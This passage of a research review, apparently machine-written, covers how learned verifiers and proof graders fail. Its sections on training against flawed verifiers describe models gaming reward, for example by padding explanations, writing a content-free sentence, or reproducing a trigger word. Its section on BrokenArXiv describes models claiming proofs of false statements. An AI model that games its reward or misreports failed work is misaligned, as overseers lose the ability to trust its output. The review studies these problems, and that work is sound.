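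A simpler method, which samples complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score, beat the unmodified search in five of eight comparisons on the two larger sets. Maximin search beat the simpler method in all eight. In these tests, scoring every step was worthwhile only when the search accounted for possible errors in the scores.

### Training on a fixed verifier's score

Training against a verifier changes what the model writes, whereas search only chooses among solutions that the model might have written anyway. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and the verifier scores each. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

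Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used only a process reward model's score as the reward and tracked answer accuracy separately. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The abstract combines the two runs, reporting rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

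In the first run, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the gain in reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had averaged 0.246 before training, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57% doesn't show better mathematics.

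In the second run, the model ended up writing only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This process reward model checks for the first wrong step, and the researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. An answer with no mathematical claims has no wrong steps. Like P(g(a)) in the even-number example, it is error-free but useless, and nothing in this training run required a solution.

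These runs are a severe test because a model this small can solve almost none of the AIME. The verifier had little correct work to reward, and accuracy had almost no room to fall. The runs show that a learned score can reach its maximum without the model improving at mathematics, but not how much accuracy a capable model would lose on problems it can often solve.

### An exact check beside a flawed verifier

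In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a non-mathematical task where a program can grade every explanation exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the model must say which features explain the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine the outcome.

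The exact grade is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set of features that the explanation cites). Suppose three features determine the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its grade is 0.55. A weaker verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives the same explanation full marks.

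Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact grade as the reward, and then with seven kinds of degraded verifier. The exact program graded every answer in every run. Before training, they also measured each verifier's ranking error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true grade on unseen rule sets was 0.731 at the start. Two figures in the last column are from two runs:

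| Verifier used as the reward | Ranking error | True grade after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses features of the same type | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.641 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 13% | 0.692 |
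| Checks only whether the features suffice | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50% | 0.714 |

Training against verifiers that checked recall or sufficiency led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true grade had fallen to 0.667. Heavy random misreading did about as much harm, but the verifier's score fell below the true grade in those runs. Someone watching only the verifier's score would have noticed a problem in the noisy runs but mistaken the padded runs for successes.

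Checking only the decision caused a different failure. The model soon got every decision right, so all the answers in a group had the same score, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A verifier that checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem would also stop providing a training signal once the model always got the answer right, even if the reasoning was still poor.

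Wrong scores did little harm when the verifier still ranked answers nearly correctly. Training against verifiers that used an outdated copy of the rules led to final grades of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as training with the exact reward. A language-model judge, tested in one run, led to 0.865. These verifiers often scored answers too high or too low, but training on group averages depends mainly on which answers score higher.

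Ten further runs with other software, settings and a second model also showed the padding effect, but it was smaller. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true grade relative to exact training by between 0.017 and 0.096 in these runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

### When training finds an error

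Some training runs tolerate very unreliable verifiers, while others collapse because of a single flaw. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. The most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

Random errors are the easiest to tolerate. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, correct answers earn s − f more reward on average than wrong ones, where s and f are again the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Training then moves in the right direction as long as s is greater than f, but more slowly as the difference shrinks.

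In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Lv reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes s 0.6 and f 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When half the rewards were reversed, s equalled f and the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% were reversed.

A verifier can therefore be good enough for training but too unreliable for accepting proofs. If 1% of submitted proofs are correct, a verifier that accepts 60% of correct proofs (s = 0.6) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4) will accept 66 wrong proofs for every correct one. Conversely, a verifier with a low average error rate can still fail in training if its errors follow a pattern that the model can reproduce.

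Egashira and colleagues tested this on simple arithmetic problems. When the verifier wrongly rewarded every answer containing a particular trigger word, final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Rewarding the trigger only half the time did not cause such a drop, because it gave the model too little advantage over ordinary answers. Training can also reinforce the trigger only if the model already produces it occasionally.

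Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger behave more like noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming problems whose overly lenient tests raised the training reward by about eight points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. Wrong rejections also tend to do less harm than wrong acceptances, because they withhold reward from good work instead of giving it to bad work.

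Language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones. On MATH-500, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based answer checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. There are exceptions, including a reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones.

### Correcting the verifier during training

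If training keeps finding a verifier's mistakes, one response is to correct the verifier as those mistakes appear. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested this on code in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. Like the access-rule experiments, theirs isn't set in mathematics, but running each program against its tests gives an exact measurement alongside the learned score.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems. The learned verifier was a deliberately simple formula that scored surface features of a program, fitted to 1,600 programs with known test results. In one run, the verifier stayed fixed. In two others, the researchers refitted it every 25 steps using new labels for 10% of the model's recent programs. The labels came from a language-model judge in one of these runs and from the real tests in the other. A fourth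 run used the tests themselves as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Highest test score | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learned verifier | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Refitted to a judge's grades | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

With the fixed verifier, the model ended with the highest reward but the worst programs, most of them only about 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Refitting the verifier prevented most of this loss of quality, and labels from the tests worked better than labels from the judge. The judge's grades differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, so its labels introduced new errors.

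These figures come from one run of each kind. The test score also fell from 0.687 to 0.460 when the tests were the reward, so a flawed verifier can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. But the gap between 0.063 and 0.460 is too large for that general decline to explain.

Reddy and Karmakar had also hoped that the verifier's error on the newly labelled programs would warn of over-optimisation. The corrections helped, but the size of that error had almost no relation to the gap between reward and test score at the same point in training (a rank correlation of 0.06).

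Other experiments needed correct labels far more often. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step, the model recovered from the milder errors. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the model continued to produce the pattern that the flawed verifier rewarded. How often a verifier needs correction thus seems to depend on the error, which nobody knows in advance.

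### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains on its own verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the main evidence here that training against a learned verifier can produce good proofs. Its developers correct the verifier too, but ordinary proofs have nothing like a test suite to supply the labels.

Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 contest problems, most of which ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them as 1, 0.5 or 0 to train the verifier. The mathematicians then graded the verifier's critiques, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier that checks critiques.

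Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's own grades less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so part of it could be over-optimisation.

Next, the researchers trained the proof writer, or generator. An early version had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore had it follow each proof with a critique and a grade of its own, and gave it the reward

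0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-critique).

The self-critique scores high only if the generator's grade is close to the verifier's and the critique is rated sound in meta-verification. A proof earns 1 if the verifier grades it as perfect and the self-critique matches. A proof with a fatal flaw earns 0.24 if the generator correctly describes the flaw, and 0 if it grades the proof as perfect. The generator therefore earns more by reporting errors it cannot fix.

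This holds only for errors that the verifier detects, and a better generator is likely to make subtler ones. Shao and colleagues therefore retrained the verifier on the newest proofs in each training round.

At first, people labelled these proofs with help from the verifier's critiques. In the last two rounds, a fully automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
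2. For each critique that reports a problem, the system runs several meta-verification checks, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the proof the lowest grade that any critique gave it, that grade becomes the label.
4. If no critique reports a problem that survives checking, the label is 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

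The procedure works because confirming a reported error is easier for a model than spotting one, and many critiques are more likely to find an error than one is. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every critique misses the same flaw, the flawed proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. The code experiment avoided this by taking its labels from real tests.

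Mathematicians graded the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. The two 2024 contests took place before the model's release, so their solutions may have been in its training data.

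Those grades are much better evidence than some of the paper's other results. The team also used the final verifier to compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of its own problems, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest in every area of mathematics tested. But the team had trained DeepSeekMath-V2, and not the other two models, to get high grades from that line of verifiers. Over-optimisation would produce the same lead as better proofs, and only independent grading can distinguish between them.

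The contest results show that a model can train on a learned verifier's grades without over-optimising. Several differences could explain why this training worked when Tiwari and colleagues' runs failed. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a far larger model that could already write some good proofs. Its verifier grades the whole proof and gives no credit for avoiding the problem, and the researchers kept retraining that verifier. The published experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

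### How far small models are a guide

All the failures described above, in search and in training, involve models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, most of them released in 2023 or 2024. Yu and colleagues' finding that guided search can lose to simpler methods also held in some of Joo and Klabjan's newer comparisons. Joo and Klabjan cite a 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues in which the disadvantage was larger in deeper searches and on unfamiliar problems. But Joo and Klabjan's generators were small too, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would remove the effect.

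Some evidence suggests that a stronger verifier's choices worsen less as the number of candidates grows. Reddy and Karmakar had a language model write 32 programs for each problem in a set, and two judges from the same family each picked the one it considered best without running the programs. As the number of programs to choose from rose from 2 to 32, the real test score of the weaker judge's picks fell from 84% to 73% of the best available program's score. The stronger judge's picks fell only from 86% to 82%, a change small enough to be chance. The problems were easy for the stronger judge, so the result may not carry over to problems at the limit of its ability.

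Stronger generators, however, can make the problem worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment, outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. A more capable model is also more likely to produce the pattern that triggers a verifier's mistake, and small models sometimes fail to exploit a flaw only because they never produce that pattern. Experiments with small models may therefore overstate the problem for a strong verifier and understate it for a strong generator.

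The evidence on training is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen many of the test problems before. A rising benchmark score, like a rising reward, therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the verifier.

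## How well learned verifiers grade finished proofs

Many of the experiments on over-optimisation compared the verifier's score with an exact measure of quality, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Written proofs have neither, so finding out how often a learned verifier misjudges them requires experts to read the same proofs and decide which are correct.

### Verdicts on 888 expert-marked proofs

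Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts with PhD-level training mark 888 proofs written by language models. The problems came from undergraduate courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would repair. Eleven models then judged the same proofs. The last column gives each model's own success rate at proving 200 undergraduate problems:

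| Model | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Undergraduate problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 26% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27% | 21% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% | 54% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 18% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 33% | 53% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45% | 9% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% | 47% |
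| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 5% | 21% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 61% | 5% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 59% |

Even the model that accepted the fewest wrong proofs accepted about a quarter of them. These rates would probably be lower on an ordinary sample, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that are hard to judge. They had a model check each candidate several times and dropped the proofs that got the same verdict every time.

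A model can also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but its score fell to 55% when Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose explanations matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a faulty or incomplete reason, which could lead an author to rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

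### Proving and grading are different skills

Kong and colleagues found only a weak relation between how well models prove theorems and how well they grade proofs. They compared each model's success at proving 31 doctoral-level problems with its judgements of 91 proofs of the same problems. The rank correlation between proving success and the overall grading score, which combined accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, was 0.21. A correlation of 1 would mean that both skills put the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

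Better provers caught more of the invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but tended to do worse on the valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort was the best prover of the eleven, but it rejected 47% of the valid proofs of these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved far fewer of the problems and rejected under 1% of the valid proofs, but it failed to find the fault in 59% of the invalid ones. With only eleven models, these correlations are rough. They also depend on a learned verifier that Kong and colleagues used to score the models' own proofs.

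Raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort increased its success on the undergraduate problems by 11 percentage points but left its grading almost unchanged. Luong and colleagues found a similar gap between solving and grading in Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy.

Part of the explanation may be that strong provers apply too strict a standard. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or an odd choice of notation as a real error. Its false acceptances are harder to explain. Two thirds of the wrong proofs it accepted contained reasoning errors, and another fifth were incomplete or had similar structural faults, although such faults were rare in its own failed proofs. The comparison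 would be more informative if it accounted for how common each kind of error was among the proofs GPT-5.5 graded.

### Partial credit on Olympiad solutions

Contest markers give partial credit, so they must judge how much an error matters. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) prepared 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, deliberately including errors, and two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. The study covers 20 models, and its main comparison on these solutions includes 14 of them.

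The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Grading without these aids is closer to research, where nobody has written a marking scheme for a new theorem.

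A grade of 5 out of 7 is neither an acceptance nor a rejection, so these results don't split neatly into false acceptances and false rejections. The average error still shows whether a model grades too generously or too harshly. With the reference material, and taking the most common of 16 grades, Kimi-K2.5 was too generous by 2.2 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh by 0.6. Some smaller models agreed less with the experts when given the reference solution, because they couldn't follow it and invented details.

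Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades by having the model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and rate how fair each justification is. The model then rates some of them again, mostly those for grades that look promising or that it has rarely checked. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models tested this way, gained only 0.02. The method needs a reference solution, so it doesn't help when the model has to grade without one.

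### What mathematicians found hard to check

Research proofs are harder for people to grade, too. *First Proof* (2026) launched a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research questions whose answers the mathematicians have found but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident in one of its proofs that experts later judged incorrect. Experts also could not agree on whether one of Google DeepMind's proofs was valid.

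In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, mathematician Daniel Litt says that models cite a real result but overstate it, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, also a mathematician, describes a reader's reaction: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Referees save time by assuming that an author who handles advanced ideas fluently has got the basics right, but that assumption can fail with AI-written proofs.

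Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe a model's answer to a first-round question about whether two probability measures are equivalent. The model assumed a false equivalence, called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and argued correctly from there to the wrong answer. Checking citations would not have exposed the error, because the model cited nothing. The study found at least one unsupported claim of this kind in each of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly weak model. An automatic audit caught four of the eight by looking for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asking a model whether the claim needed support. It missed proofs that used no such phrase but applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold. All eight proofs were flawed, so the study can't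 show how often the audit would reject a correct one.

The second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), used a process close to journal refereeing. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves, received 39 solutions, and gave each a random animal name to hide which system had written it. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them independently reviewed each solution. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgements. An editorial board then used their reports to give each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

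A solution passed if it needed only minor revisions and failed if it needed major ones, so the organisers gave referees a test for errors and gaps. An error was minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct solution could not fail for poor writing or missing citations alone. By this standard, at least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

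The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions worked through routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One solution to a probability problem relied on two lemmas attributed to the literature. Neither seemed to appear in the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. A verifier that averages scores for individual steps could rate such a proof highly, since most of its steps are routine and correct.

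### Checking a proof in pieces

One response is to make each claim explicit before judging it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a language model rewrite a proof as a set of small modules, still in ordinary language. Each module gives its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks each module separately, treating any other modules used in it as correct. The last step is to decide which of the reported errors matter.

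In one Olympiad proof, an early lemma established that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later module used the lemma as if it proved that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader of a long proof may remember the lemma only roughly and miss the change, but the checker had the exact statement and caught the error.

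Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with a direct request to find the errors. They used 200 model-written contest proofs with expert labels for every step, 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and 16 proofs from First Proof's second round with 24 errors that the referees identified. At any given precision (the share of reported errors that are real), the modular method found more of the known errors on all three sets. On the contest proofs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms.

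Both methods combine several runs and count a step as wrong if any run flags it, so more runs catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The user has to balance missed errors against false alarms. The First Proof set is too small to give reliable rates for research mathematics.

### What a generator's own claims are worth

A grader's job is easier if the system that writes the proofs admits when it has failed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models do so with BrokenArXiv, a monthly test in which models are asked to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. One question from August is to prove that in some non-commutative finite group of odd order, two random elements commute with probability exactly 1/17.

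Every statement is false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge, a language model, only has to classify what the response claims. A response scores 0 if it claims to prove the false statement, 1 if it proves an altered statement without saying so, 2 if it admits to a change, a gap or a failure, and 3 if it says that the statement is false. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

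When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. In the harder August edition, none of the 168 responses from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made this error. The model identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91. OpenAI's later GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80% and 86% in the editions from August to October, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77% or 78%.

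A model that always gave up would score 67%. None of the open models tested beat that, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 54% in August to 40% in October. To score 40%, it must have claimed to prove the false statement or an altered version of it in at least two of every five responses. Even leading models therefore vary widely in how honestly they report failed proofs.

Far fewer wrong proofs could get past a grader if the generator reported when it had failed. Suppose a generator can prove 100 of 1,000 problems, and its grader accepts 79% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones. If the generator submits something for every problem, the grader accepts 79 correct proofs and 135 wrong ones. If the generator instead reports 95% of its failures, only 45 wrong proofs reach the grader, which accepts about seven. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the grader is likely to accept wrong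 proofs that the generator also missed more often than it accepts wrong proofs in general.

BrokenArXiv doesn't measure whether models give wrong proofs of true statements. A model could learn to recognise implausible statements and still overlook gaps in its proofs of plausible ones. The instructions also matter. BrokenArXiv asks the model only to try to prove a statement, whereas OpenAI's prompt for First Proof's second round told the model not to return until it had a complete proof.

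First Proof's third round, in October 2026, tested claims about both true and false statements by scoring a wrong answer lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a missing solution, and that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *From Solvers to Research* observes that the evaluation therefore accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. Anthropic's system, Siege, saved the referees some work by declining five of the ten problems, but only three of its five submissions were correct.

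### The case for learned graders

Formal checking avoids most of these errors, so a learned grader is worth using only if it can do something a formal checker cannot. Its clearest advantage is that it can grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Barkallah and colleagues point out that the formal libraries needed to state modern research mathematics are far from complete, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. AI systems now write many formal proofs themselves, but more than half of the results in OpenAI's October release still lacked a complete Lean certificate, so those results have to be judged another way.

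Learned graders also save time and labour. First Proof needed thirty experts and two days to grade 39 solutions, while a model can grade thousands of proofs overnight. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, however, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) consider reliable grading of open-ended proofs prohibitively expensive at scale because it requires the strongest models. They used the cheaper gpt-oss-120b on problems with known final answers, where it checked first the answer and then the completeness of the argument. Its verdicts on 200 solutions were 93.5% accurate, judged against GPT-5.4 with people settling the disagreements.

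The same cheap model accepted 61% of the wrong proofs in Kong and colleagues' set when it had no answer to check against. When they gave it the experts' analysis and asked only whether another model's critique matched, it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the help available, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that cheap graders work best when they have an expert's analysis to check against, which rarely exists for a new theorem.

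Learned graders should also improve as the models behind them improve. In Kong and colleagues' test, false acceptances fell from 35% with GPT-5.2 to 27% with GPT-5.5, and false rejections fell from 33% to 21%. But stronger models don't always grade better. Claude Opus 4.8 proved more undergraduate problems than every other model except GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, but it also accepted the most wrong proofs. Models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra, may grade considerably better.

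Training a model to grade proofs can help more than using a stronger general model. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weakest graders in their table, and trained it on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs. They rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that matched the experts'. Because most of these proofs were wrong, the trained model rejected 43% of correct proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data reduced this to 19%. They then ran the grader eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did.

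| Grader, on 94 proofs kept out of training | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 48% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 20% | 37% |
| Trained grader, eight runs | 15% | 21% |

The trained grader beat much larger models on both kinds of error, which is the best evidence here for the approach. But it was tested on only 94 proofs, so each rate could easily be off by several points. An error rate of 15% is also high for a final judge. By the base-rate formula, about one in six of the proofs it accepts would be wrong even if half of the submitted proofs were correct. It would be more useful for choosing which proofs an expert should read first, or for finding errors that the author can then confirm.

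### Wrong labels and changing proofs

All these error rates are accurate only if the experts are right. The two experts in the Olympiad study gave the same grade only 58% of the time, although their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time. If 5% of the proofs that experts mark as valid contain an error they missed, a perfect grader would appear to reject 5% of valid proofs. The research papers that Barkallah and colleagues used have the same problem, because the papers are labeled only with errors that their authors disclosed. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has noticed.

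Wrong labels can also inflate a grader's score. If the model overlooks the same subtle gap as the experts who labelled the proof, its mistake counts as a correct acceptance. Agreement with the experts therefore becomes less informative as models approach the experts' reliability.

Error rates also depend on which proofs the grader receives. Kong and colleagues' trained grader accepted 15% of the wrong proofs in the test set, which they had chosen to be hard to judge. The grader accepted only 2.2% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts at the doctoral-level problems. Nearly all of those attempts must have been wrong, so the grader's false acceptance rate on that model's proofs can't have been much above 2%.

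The earlier experiments showed that the rate can also rise when a stronger model writes the proofs or when developers train the generator against the grader. None of the fixed test sets contains proofs from a generator trained against the grader being tested. To learn how often the grader is wrong after such training, experts would have to mark a fresh sample of the proofs it accepts.

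## Bugs found in proof checkers that are in use

Formal checkers are programs and can have bugs. If a bug lets a checker accept one contradiction, the checker can be made to accept a "proof" of anything. Developers have found bugs like this in earlier versions of virtually all the well-known proof assistants, including HOL Light, Isabelle, Mizar and Coq (now called Rocq). Because the resulting mistakes aren't spread over ordinary proofs, formal checkers have no steady error rate like the trained grader's 15%.

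In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu pointed out that Isabelle/HOL accepted two definitions that depended on each other. One defined a type T whose members were "true" and c, where c was a truth value still to be defined. The other defined c as the statement that T has two different members. Together the definitions are contradictory, because if c is true, T has only one member, which makes c false, and if c is false, T has two members, which makes c true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it didn't follow dependencies that passed through a type. Kunčar and Popescu designed a stricter check and proved that it keeps definitions consistent.

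### How competitions handled wrong answers

Automated provers and solvers are more exposed to soundness bugs than proof assistants, because much of the code that makes them fast also has to be correct. Before CASC, the yearly world championship for theorem provers, the organisers test each prover on some problems whose conjectures don't follow from the axioms. If a prover reports a proof of one, its developers must repair the prover or withdraw it. The organisers also disqualify a prover if an unsoundness is found later, but before they publish their report, unless someone can show that the bug didn't affect its results.

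These tests find only the bugs that the chosen problems trigger, and random testing finds more. In 2009, Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere fed randomly generated formulas to leading SMT solvers, programs that check whether formulas about things like arithmetic and arrays can be true, and got incorrect results. In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su reported 45 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two SMT solvers already in wide use, and 29 of the bugs affected soundness. They found the bugs by combining pairs of formulas with known answers into larger formulas whose answers they also knew.

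The SAT solver competitions adopted a better remedy, which was to require solvers to prove their "no" answers. A SAT solver decides whether its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A "yes" is easy to check because the solver can print the values it chose. A "no" can't be checked so easily on its own, so the solver has to supply a certificate, which is a list of clauses that a simple program can check one at a time.

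The incomplete literal selection failed on the four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". A certificate that they cannot all be satisfied needs two lines, the clause A and the empty clause. For the first line, the checker assumes that A is false. Then "A or B" forces B to be true and "A or not B" forces it to be false, so A must be true. For the second line, the checker uses A in the other two clauses. "Not A or B" then forces B to be true and "not A or not B" forces it to be false, so the four clauses contradict each other. This check does not depend on how the solver found the two lines.

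In 2013 the SAT Competition ran tracks in which a "no" counted only if it came with a certificate, and the organisers later extended the rule to the main track. Mathematicians also used certificates. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Their solver found a colouring for n = 7,824 but none for 7,825. Because a failed search by complicated software is weak evidence that no colouring exists, they had the solver produce a certificate, which was about 200 terabytes.

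### The Collatz "disproof"

A proof in Lean is also a certificate, and the kernel is its checker. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel wrongly accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

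Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), gives the maintainers' account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and Lean (2026) announced a patched version the same day. The quick fix depended on Gopinathan's reduction, since the original disproof had already been public for three days.

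The disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel omitted a type check when handling nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Nanoda made that check, but its older version omitted a different one. The disproof used an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its current version no longer had it.

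Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though an exploit that fits two separate gaps looks deliberate. Kumar also can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both discoveries came in the same month because strong enough models had just become available.

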